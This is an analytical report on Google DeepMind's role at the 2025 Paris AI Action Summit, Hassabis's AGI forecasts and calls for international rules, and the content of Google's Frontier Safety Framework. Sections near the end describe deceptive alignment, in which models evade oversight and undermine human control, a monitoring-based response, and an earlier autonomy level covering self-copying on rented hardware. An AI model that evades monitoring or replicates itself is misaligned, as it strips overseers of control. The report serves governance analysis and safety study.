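# Google DeepMind at the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

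## The Paris summit and Google's part in it

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Government leaders, companies, researchers and civil-society groups from more than 100 countries attended. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, addressed the summit. Over the same two days, Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gave a talk and several interviews about artificial general intelligence and the dangers of a race to build it. On 4 February, six days before the summit opened, Google had published a second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a protocol for detecting and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. It also published a rewritten set of AI Principles that dropped an earlier pledge not to build weapons.

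Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. Pichai heads both Google and Alphabet. Hassabis won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities humans have. Most safety documents of the period deal instead with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Google's frontier models are called Gemini. A model's weights are a very large collection of numbers that store what it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and remove most of its safeguards, which is why safety plans devote so much space to preventing theft of the weights.

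The events ran over eleven days:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February | Google publishes version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework and the new AI Principles |
| 9 February | Hassabis speaks at Google's own event in Paris |
| 10 February | The summit opens; Pichai gives his speech; Hassabis gives Bloomberg an interview |
| 11 February | US Vice President JD Vance speaks; the summit closes |
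| 12 February | The Economist's conversation with Hassabis; Google's staff meeting |
| 14 February | Axios publishes its interview with Hassabis |

The 9 February event took place in Google's Paris offices, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Is 'Biggest Shift of Our Lifetimes', Says Google Boss*, so Hassabis was speaking on the sidelines of the summit. Axios (2025) interviewed him during the summit but published the interview three days after it closed.

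### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Britain held the first summit in the series, the "AI Safety Summit", at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration that acknowledged AI's "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", as the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade reported. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) lists the concerns as the risks of frontier models, criminal misuse of publicly available models, and possible threats to human existence. Britain also announced the first government AI safety institute, and the summit led to a scientific survey of AI safety, the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, led the report with 96 experts nominated by 30 countries and three international bodies. It came out on 29 January 2025 and, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International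 Report on AI Safety* (2025), was meant to inform the discussions in Paris.

South Korea and Britain ran the second summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Severe risks still led the agenda. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities, such as helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, would pose severe risks without safeguards. In the same announcement, the countries also stressed "innovation and inclusivity" as they looked ahead to the French summit. The agenda had begun to widen before France took over, although critics later blamed France for the change.

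France then took it much further, starting with the name. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI and the summit's chief organiser, explained the change on a podcast, the Washington AI Network (2024), in July 2024. She said the word "safety" "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so discourages people from taking the initiative, while "action" was meant to show that governments were not meeting just to meet. The agenda had five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The trust theme included what remained of the Bletchley programme.

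Much of the talk in Paris was about money. According to Olson's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. Around the same time, the European Commission unveiled InvestAI, a €200 billion programme. The second day included a business gathering at Station F, a Paris start-up campus. Axios's *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* cites Pichai's speech as one example of the prevailing mood. OpenAI executives told Axios that, in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in getting data centres built at home than in discussing safety. OpenAI had its own reasons to welcome that interest, but the public programme supports its executives' account.

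### What the companies promised in Seoul

For Google, the most important result of the earlier summits was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that sixteen companies made in Seoul. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists "Google / Google DeepMind" among them, so both the laboratory and its owner made the commitments.

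The text contains a deadline. In the copy that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves, each company undertakes to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". The framework has to cover a sequence of steps:

- The company assesses the risks of a frontier model across its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
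- It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it, and it monitors how close a model is to them. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.
- It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, by changing how the model behaves and by protecting unreleased model weights.
- It lays down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. In the extreme case, where no safeguard is good enough, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

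The companies also promised to assign responsibility and resources for all this internally, to be open with the public about how they carry it out, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking them.

These are real promises, and the last step is especially strong, but they leave the companies plenty of room. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". It may withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the benefit to society. It may also change its approach later if it announces the change publicly and gives reasons. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments. Bengio welcomed them when they came out but added that regulation would have to accompany them. Google DeepMind's general counsel, Tom Lue, expected them to "help establish important best practices" among the leading developers.

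The deadline explains well why Google published on 4 February, though it did not strictly require a new document. The British announcement asked companies for frameworks "where they have not done so already", and Google DeepMind already had one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts it among three frameworks that already contained the elements called for in the Seoul text. The February version was therefore an update, published just before the governments' deadline. The Seoul commitments did not, however, call for companies to revise general principles such as Google's AI Principles, or set a date for doing so.

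### The statement and the two refusals

The summit ended with a statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full with its signatories. It sets out six priorities, including wider access to AI, sustainability, the future of work and avoiding market concentration. It also announces a platform for public interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and notes that participants had discussed AI's energy use at a summit for the first time.

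The statement covers safety in one short paragraph. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. They do not mention catastrophic misuse, loss of human control, or whether the sixteen companies had produced the frameworks due that week.

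The list of signatories has 58 states, including China, India and France, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Press reports often gave the number as 60 countries. The United States and the United Kingdom are not on the list. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* points out that several other governments that had signed at Bletchley, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, are also missing.

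A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain had not signed the declaration because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Some observers found the explanation weak. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had trouble pinpointing what in the text the government disagreed with. In July 2025 a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated the government's explanation to a member of the House of Lords in almost the same words.

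The American government declined to explain itself, according to the Law Gazette, but Vance's speech makes its reasons fairly clear. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He made four points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025): American AI should remain the world's gold standard; too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"; AI must stay free of ideological bias; and the administration would keep AI's growth friendly to workers. He also said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws on US tech companies", and he complained about two European laws, the Digital Services Act and the data-protection regulation GDPR. Google is one of the largest companies those laws apply to. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the future of AI "is not going to be won by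 hand-wringing about safety". Macron, by contrast, defended the need for rules.

### The critics and the organisers

Bengio wrote on X that science showed major risks on a time horizon that required world leaders to take them much more seriously, and that "The summit missed this opportunity." Dario Amodei, who runs Google's competitor Anthropic, used nearly the same phrase. In a statement published by Anthropic, he named three neglected subjects: keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and the economic upheaval it may bring. He and Bengio wanted somewhat different things, since Vance also cared about the first of these subjects. But Amodei was more practical about the Seoul commitments. He was glad that companies had committed to follow safety plans before the summit, and he wanted governments to enforce transparency about those plans and help measure the risks,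 with outside evaluators taking part.

The harshest account is *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, from Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. It criticises the organisers for relegating the International AI Safety Report to a side event while executives took the main stage. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had seen a leaked draft of the statement and called its omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Transformer overstates its case when it claims that the summit ignored the Seoul promises entirely, because the statement mentions them. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also reports that loss of control was discussed at some of the side events.

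In the July 2024 interview, Bouverot said there should be no further voluntary commitments, and that governments should take stock of the existing ones and move towards technical standards. She doubted that talk of frontier models meant much to citizens around the world. She said countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia wanted computing power, data and training so that they could take part at all. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," she told the news agency AFP, according to The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*. Before the summit she also said there was no evidence at the time of AI escaping human control, although her article of 14 February, Bouverot (2025), lists loss of control among the concerns that AI raises. France had meanwhile announced its own safety institute, INESIA, on 3 February.

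Her argument for a wider agenda is good, especially for countries that were not represented at Bletchley, but it doesn't explain the lack of follow-up on the commitments. Her own plan included taking stock of them, but the statement only notes that they exist.

### The initiatives Google backed

Google put its name to two ventures that began at the summit. Neither is mainly about severe risks from frontier models.

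The larger is Current AI, a partnership to develop AI in the public interest, which started on 11 February with $400 million. It plans to widen access to datasets, pay for open-source tools and measure AI's social and environmental effects, with health care and linguistic diversity among its main areas. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists Google as a funder and a "core partner", alongside the French government, the software company Salesforce and several foundations. The announcement has no breakdown by funder, so it does not show how much Google contributed.

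ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, is a nonprofit that launched a day earlier. It provides free, open-source software that helps online services detect, review and report child sexual abuse material, and it plans to use large language models in that work. According to ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025), it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. Google is a founding partner, as are OpenAI, the chat service Discord and the games company Roblox.

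## What Pichai and Hassabis said in Paris

Pichai's speech was the only prepared text among the two men's remarks that week. Hassabis's remarks come from an event at Google's offices, press interviews, a conversation on stage and a recording of a staff meeting. A chief executive's speech to heads of government is close to company policy, and its omissions matter as well as its contents, because the company had time to consider both. Interviews and stage conversations are a better guide to what a speaker believes, but they don't commit anyone to anything, and it is risky to read much into a loose phrase.

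### Pichai's speech

Pichai (2025), in *The AI Action Summit*, predicted that history would see the moment as "the beginning of a golden age of innovation". Google published the text "as prepared for delivery", so the speech he gave may have differed, though Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* quotes its best-known line as he delivered it.

Pichai opened his case by saying that the price developers pay to use AI models had fallen by 97% in 18 months, from four dollars per million tokens to 13 cents. A token is a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and AI companies charge by the token. He did not name the models he was comparing, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from developers being able to use smaller models. He also said Google expected to make about $75 billion of capital investments in 2025, and that the major technology companies had together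 committed $300 billion. Much of the rest was examples, including AlphaFold, flood forecasts covering 700 million people, and 110 new languages in Google Translate.

Pichai said the benefits depended on four conditions. First, countries need both people who build with AI and people who adopt it. They also need infrastructure, and they have to prepare their workers. Finally, everyone has to pursue the most useful applications boldly and responsibly. Pichai discussed the risks under this last condition, naming inaccuracy, misuse such as deepfakes, the effect on work, the need for energy and the digital divide. He was reassuring about work, citing an estimate that generative AI would soon assist people in a majority of European jobs, while 7% of jobs would face automation.

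He then gave four tests of successful public policy:

- It addresses risks "without stymying innovation".
- It draws on existing laws and fills the gaps, instead of creating entirely new ones.
- It aligns rules across countries, because AI "can't flourish" under a patchwork of them.
- It drives investment in infrastructure, people and adoption, including adoption by governments themselves.

A company that sells AI in most countries would want all of this anyway. But Hassabis also wanted common rules that week, for a different reason. Pichai said that differing rules hold the technology back, while Hassabis thought competing countries would let safety slip. To satisfy both men, a single set of rules would have to be strict enough for Hassabis and light enough for Pichai.

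Pichai's prepared text doesn't mention AGI or people losing control of AI systems. Its widely quoted line is "The biggest risk could be missing out." He supported this by saying that every generation fears what new technology will do to the next and is almost always wrong. He said he had learned maths with logarithmic tables and felt uncomfortable watching his children learn it with smartphones, but they turned out fine. This reasonably answers worries about habits, and perhaps about jobs, but not the worry that a system might escape human control, which no earlier generation has faced. Pichai did hedge with "could be", and he was speaking to governments that might well adopt AI too slowly. Still, he ranked missing out above other risks without mentioning the worst ones.

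A year later, at the next summit, in New Delhi, he described a larger role for governments. Pichai (2026), in *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, said they had a vital role as regulators, "setting important rules of the road and addressing key risks". He did not repeat the line about missing out. His passage on responsibility covered access to AI, changes in work and the authenticity of online content. He again did not mention AGI or loss of control, and leaving them out of two prepared speeches looks deliberate.

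### When Hassabis expects AGI

Hassabis talked about AGI often. At the Google event on 9 February he said that "maybe we are only, you know, perhaps 5 years or something away". *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work' out of China*, a CNBC report carried by NBC Miami, puts this under the heading "AGI 5 years away", which leaves out his hedges. Three days later, on stage with Amodei, he gave AGI "maybe a 50% chance in five years", or around the end of the decade.

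The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, moderated that conversation, and *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026) reprints an edited transcript. The transcript contains errors, such as "genetic systems" where Hassabis must have said "agentic". But its record of his forecast is reliable, because Minton Beddoes read the forecast back to him at Davos in January 2026 and he said he was on the same kind of timeline. The World Economic Forum transcribed that session separately.

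Hassabis gave only a rough date on 9 February, but on 12 February he gave a 50% chance of AGI by early 2030, which leaves an equal chance that it arrives later or never. He did not say how the chances were spread over the years. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 13% annually, with a one-in-four chance of no AGI by early 2035. The two statements are compatible if "5 years" was his middle estimate, but someone who heard only the first could easily have taken 2030 for a due date.

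On stage, Hassabis also explained why he expected a longer wait than Amodei did. He said no existing system could have invented general relativity with the information Einstein had at the time. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the world champion at the board game Go and played a celebrated move, number 37, but Hassabis asked whether a system could invent a game as beautiful as Go. Both examples are about originality, and he ended the conversation by hoping for systems that can propose an interesting conjecture as well as solve one.

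The relativity test is hard to apply to modern models because their training data includes Einstein's work. Hassabis proposed a stricter version in February 2026. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, by the Chinese technology writer 程 (2026), the system would receive only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901. It would then have to derive, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. This test would be fair because the answers are known and the system can't have seen them. The Go test has no known answer, so people would have to judge the beauty of the game.

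Hardly anyone could pass either test. That is consistent with Hassabis's definition, since AGI has to show all the capabilities humans have, including Einstein's. But a system that couldn't discover relativity could still help someone make a weapon, so his date for AGI is a poor guide to when the dangers begin.

In Paris, Amodei forecast that 2026 or 2027 would bring a model that could do anything a human can do remotely, at the level of a Nobel laureate and across many fields, including tasks that take months. His forecast differs from Hassabis's partly because Hassabis, as he said at Davos, counts robotics as part of AGI, whereas Amodei's model only has to work remotely. The rest of the gap comes from their disagreement over whether AI can speed up its own development. Amodei expects models that write code and do AI research to build their successors faster and faster. Hassabis agreed that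 this could work in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer quickly, but said that natural science needs slow experiments and that "one or two missing ingredients" might remain. According to Fortune (2026), he also doubted that models built exactly like today's would reach AGI.

His forecasts have since moved:

| When | What Hassabis said | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2025 | "perhaps 5 years or something" | Around early 2030 |
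| 12 February 2025 | 50% chance in five years | Even odds by early 2030 |
| January 2026 | The same timeline, but also "five to 10 years away" | Even odds by about 2030, or some time from 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | A very good chance within five years | By spring 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | Roughly mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

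The last three entries come from a Chinese news site, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Hassabis gave the October forecast in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, and Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, gives the same figure in English. Much of the shortening since Paris is due to time passing. Five years from February 2025 was little more than three years away by October 2026, so his expected date had moved earlier by between four months and a year and a half. The bigger change is from the "five to 10 years" he mentioned at Davos, which never fitted well with his 50% figure.

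By October, Hassabis was also speaking in a different role, having stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (ANI, 2026) reports that he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory.

### Why he wants international rules

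On stage in Paris, Hassabis named two big risks. Bad actors could use a general-purpose technology for harm, and AI systems could get out of control or have the wrong values or goals. He told Axios that agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own, would be built because they would be more useful, and would then be "even more powerful in the wrong hands". He thought open-source release made the problem of misuse harder, although he called Google a "huge proponent" of open source.

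Hassabis thinks researchers can solve the technical problem of keeping AI safe if they have time to work on it and the best people work together. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* paraphrases him as saying that racing makes safety harder. He made the same claim in his own words at Davos, where he said that with separate projects "racing each other", it becomes much harder to ensure that systems are technically safe. Presumably this is because a developer that stops to test its models loses ground to one that doesn't. Rules could remove that disadvantage if they applied to everyone, but if a single country adopts them, its developers slow down and those elsewhere catch up. This is why he insisted to Axios that "it has to be international", since otherwise "you'll get nations competing".

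He said international agreement seemed "very difficult for the world to do", and the example of climate change did not encourage him. The refusal of the United States and Britain to sign the summit statement was further evidence of the difficulty.

Hassabis had two institutions in mind. One was a "CERN for AGI", an international collaboration on "the last few steps towards building the first AGIs", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run jointly. The other was an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to monitor which projects were sensible and which were taking more risks. Ideally, he would also have liked something like the United Nations, but he thought geopolitics ruled it out.

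A joint laboratory would end the race by putting the competitors on one team, while an inspectorate would let the race continue and monitor it. The laboratory is much more radical, because Google would have to share the final stage of what may be its most valuable product, and Hassabis did not say on stage that it would. An inspectorate would require less of the companies, but it would need something to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium, and AI inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, but they would struggle if developers learned to build powerful models with much less computing.

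### The trouble with DeepSeek

Many people in Paris were thinking about that possibility because of DeepSeek. In January the Chinese company had published a model that it said it had trained for a fraction of the usual cost, and technology shares had fallen sharply. Hassabis discussed DeepSeek at least four times in four days.

At the Google event on 9 February, Hassabis said DeepSeek's model was "probably the best work" he had seen from China. He said it showed "extremely good engineering" and changed things "on a geopolitical scale". But he also said that it contained no new scientific advance, that the hype was somewhat exaggerated, and that Google's own Gemini 2.0 Flash models were more efficient.

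Hassabis was more critical the next day on Bloomberg Television. DeepSeek had reported spending $5.6 million on computing, and he called the idea that it had built its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). He said the figure seemed to cover only the final round of training, which is a fair point even from a competitor. He added that DeepSeek appeared to have trained its model on the outputs of Western models, a technique called distillation, but he gave no specifics. He also said that Gemini was more efficient for its performance, adding, "We just don't talk about it very much." Nobody outside Google could check this without figures for Gemini.

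On 12 February Hassabis answered a question about DeepSeek at Google's staff meeting. NBC Philadelphia's *Google AI chief tells employees company has ‘all the ingredients'*, which is based on audio of the meeting, quotes him as saying that Google had "more efficient, more performant models" and could "maintain our leadership into this year". He also called DeepSeek's team the best he had seen from China and "something to be taken seriously". On stage the same day, Minton Beddoes asked him whether DeepSeek's success meant that a small group of leading companies could no longer agree on terms among themselves. Hassabis answered that it showed "some international dialogue is needed". This may be true, but it explains why an agreement was desirable, not whether one was still possible.

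Within one day, he had presented DeepSeek to his staff as a rival that Google could beat and to the public as a reason for countries to cooperate. These positions are compatible, because a laboratory can support international cooperation and still compete, and one that slowed down alone might only let a less careful one take the lead. Amodei made the same case at Davos, saying that Anthropic would not simply slow down, since "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace.

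However, the defence depends on which rival Google is racing. If Google had better and cheaper models than DeepSeek, it had a lead over its Chinese rival and could use some of that time for extra testing. Google could reply that it had no such lead over OpenAI. That is probably right, since Minton Beddoes recalled at Davos that people had thought Google was behind OpenAI at the time. But OpenAI and Google are both American companies, so one government could set rules for both. Amodei made this point too, arguing that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" they could work that out.

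Hassabis's case for international rules is therefore strongest in the longer term, when Chinese laboratories may have caught up. It is a weaker reason for companies or governments to wait for a worldwide agreement before acting.

### Afterwards

In April 2025 Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, told Axios, "I think safety has become a bad word in a certain political sphere," though he said he had not seen this among researchers. He also said AI "can and should be regulated". Legg was promoting a 145-page Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety. It covers misuse and misalignment, which are close to Hassabis's two risks, as well as accidents and the harm that several AI systems might do together. Axios contrasted Legg's comments with Pichai's line about missing out.

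At Davos, Hassabis went further than he had in Paris, calling for minimum safety standards for deploying AI. He said it might be good to go at a "slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, but that this would need coordination. As the session ran out of time, he repeated that slower would be better for the world, and Minton Beddoes replied, "But you guys could do something about that," according to Gee's transcript.

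In July 2026 Hassabis called for the creation of an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). Yet in the October interview he objected to legislating for a technology that people do not fully understand, because the result would almost certainly be bad regulation, which he considered worse than none. These positions are compatible if experts write the standards and legislators hold back. Even so, his objection is odd given that he also predicts AGI within three years, which leaves little time for people to understand the technology first.

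Pichai signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 with President Trump and the heads of several other AI companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have board committees review the findings. These steps have no legal force, but the accord left open the possibility of turning them into law later. The accord's title refers to "superintelligence", a term that goes well beyond anything in Pichai's Paris speech. IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We have to make sure we are addressing the risks". He compared the new procedures to the financial controls that large corporations already use.

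Six weeks later, on 9 November 2026, Macron hosted a meeting, largely by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came closer to what Hassabis had asked for. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the full text. Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models for risks including loss of control. Developers promise to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to build mechanisms for shutting their models down, including during training. The Call also includes plans for sharing information about serious incidents. It falls far short of creating a CERN or an inspectorate, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, points out that it sets no shared limits on risk.

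Google did not sign, though OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral did. Stanciuc lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each, including Britain and Japan. Neither list includes Google. Meta and the United States did not sign either, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

Stanciuc gives no reason for Google's absence, and Google does not seem to have offered one publicly. Google may have objected to a clause that commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, under those authorities' oversight. This is a guess, based on the lack of any similar clause in the White House accord. A preference for that accord alone can't explain Google's absence, because the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it as well. Independent evaluation is also an unlikely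 obstacle, since Pichai had just agreed to outside audits. Google could still sign. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, reports that the declaration remains open to new signatories.

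## What the Frontier Safety Framework commits Google to

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's plan for dealing with the two big risks Hassabis names, misuse and loss of control, in its own models. He was one of the executives who led the work on version 2.0. The document is nine pages long and covers only severe risks. Google handles other risks under separate policies, including its AI Principles.

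Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) relies on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model could, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. The company says it chose cautious levels, but that it is "not clear to what extent CCLs might translate to harm" in the real world.

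### From the first test to release

For misuse, the procedure has six steps:

1. Google runs "early warning evaluations" on its most powerful models. Testers give the model tools and supporting software, because its eventual users will have them too.
2. The tests have an alert threshold, which is lower than the CCL. A model that crosses it may reach the CCL before Google tests again.
3. Google then works out how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which a company body reviews and approves.
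4. Staff protect the model's weights against theft and build safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering what users ask. They also write a safety case, an argument that these measures have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.
5. A company body reviews the safety case. The model goes on general release only if that body finds the case adequate.
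6. After release, Google keeps attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses, and updates the safety case.

Google needs the alert threshold because it doesn't test continuously. Suppose a score of 80 on some test corresponds to a CCL, and scores rise by 10 points between rounds of testing. An alert threshold of 75 would be too high, because a model could score 74 in one round and its successor 84 in the next. Google would have to set the threshold at 70 or lower. It says it may test more often, or move the threshold, if progress speeds up.

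### The levels and the security they call for

Version 2.0 has five Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for misuse. Google recommends a security level (SL) for each. The security levels follow a scale from the research institute RAND, on which higher levels protect against stronger attackers.

| CCL | What the model could do | Security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Substantially help someone with few resources to cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | SL 2 |
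| Cyber autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of attacking poorly defended organisations, for example by automating the whole attack | SL 2 |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less, compared with using 2024 AI | SL 2 |
| Machine learning R&D uplift 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | SL 3 |
| Machine learning R&D autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost | SL 4 |

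Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) gives examples of what these levels may involve. SL 2 includes access controls, physical security and detection of suspicious activity. SL 3 adds measures to stop anyone from accessing the weights on their own, and SL 4 isolates the weights further and strengthens data centres.

The framework calls for less protection against theft for a model that helps people kill on a large scale than for one that does AI research. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from the weapons model have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. Strict security for a model that helps with cyberattacks might do more harm than good, because defenders may benefit from AI as well. A model that automates AI research needs more protection because a thief with enough computing power could use it to build models more dangerous than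 any of the others.

A weakness in the argument about weapons is that a poorly funded group doesn't have to steal the weights if a more capable thief steals and publishes them. Google does acknowledge that a leak could be highly damaging, and in 2026 it raised the level for weapons.

### A model that doubles the pace of research

Suppose Google is testing a model that lets its researchers do a year's work in eight months, which is where Google has set its alert threshold. The company concludes that a slightly better version will reach the CCL, where a year's progress would take six months. One of its councils approves a response plan. The security team then raises protection of the weights to SL 3, while others build safeguards to stop outsiders from using the model to develop dangerous AI.

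Next, staff write a safety case, which must cover how likely misuse is and how bad the consequences would be. The model goes on general release only if the council accepts the case. If testers later find a way around the safeguards, Google revises both the safeguards and the case.

However, the council's decision on the safety case covers only general release. Under version 2.0, Google could use the model in its own research, where the doubling would happen, without a safety case. Google recognised part of the problem, writing that models at the two research levels may require measures beyond security and safeguards on release, so that safety work and social institutions can keep up.

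### Models that might undermine human control

Version 2.0 has a separate section on deceptive alignment, which Google describes as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. Google takes no position on how likely this is. The section sets out two levels of "instrumental reasoning", a model's ability to work out how to achieve its goals.

At the first level, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google proposes to respond with automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning when the stakes are high. At the second level, Google can't rule this out even with monitoring. Google has no mitigation for the second level yet and lists the problem as future work.

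A developer could therefore argue that a model is safe by showing either that the model can't undermine control or that monitoring would catch it if it tried. To test the monitoring, the developer would assume that the model was trying to evade it. Once both arguments fail, the model has reached the second level, and Google can then rely only on a general provision that it may halt development or release.

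### What changed from version 1.0

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, had a CCL for autonomy but none for deceptive alignment. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google removed this level in version 2.0. It said that the new section on deceptive alignment covered most of the advanced risk, and that the remaining misuse risk needed only SL 2 and no special safeguards on release. Removing the level is reasonable as long as Google treats the new section as seriously as the old level, but Google called the new section "exploratory".

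Google also replaced its two biological levels with the single CBRN level. This change added chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons but removed a level for models that help experts develop new biological threats. The threshold for accelerating research changed from tripling the pace of algorithmic progress to roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. The new threshold is not necessarily stricter, because AI progress also comes from larger computers and more data.

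Some changes strengthened the framework. Version 1.0 described several grades of security but didn't assign them to CCLs, and it reserved safety cases for the higher grades of safeguard. Version 2.0 assigns a security level to every misuse CCL and requires a safety case for each one a model reaches.

In version 2.0, Google intends to test its models "regularly", which is vaguer than its aim in version 1.0 of testing them after every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with improvements in methods and data.

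Google also weakened its wording on halts. In 2024 it wrote that if safeguards weren't ready in time, it "would put on hold" further development or release, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching a CCL unprotected. In 2025 it wrote that the response plan "may involve" a hold. Both versions are weaker than the promise to halt that Google made in Seoul.

### Promises and hedges

The firmest promise in version 2.0 is that Google will not generally release a model that has reached a critical capability level (CCL) for misuse until a company body has accepted the model's safety case. Google also says without qualification that it will assess the risk whenever a model crosses an alert threshold.

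But Google's own bodies judge all this. Version 2.0 names three that may approve response plans: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council. Google may consult outside experts "as needed", but they can't block a release. The outside audit that Pichai agreed to at the White House in 2026 would add some independent scrutiny.

Google's promise to inform governments is weaker still. It applies only if Google itself concludes that a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Even then, Google only "aims" to share information, subject to confidentiality and where sharing would help the development of safe AI. So a government might never hear about a model that reached a CCL if Google thought its safeguards were good enough.

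The security levels are recommendations for the whole industry. Google may lower them if other widely available models have similar abilities and haven't demonstrably contributed to severe harm, or if it decides the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

### The clause about rivals

Google's broadest hedge, near the beginning, is that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

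Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains the reasoning, calling security "a collective-action problem". Suppose Google and four other companies have models that can help attack a power grid, and the other four guard their weights badly. A thief would steal the weights from one of those four. Google would then have spent money and time on better security that hardly reduced the danger.

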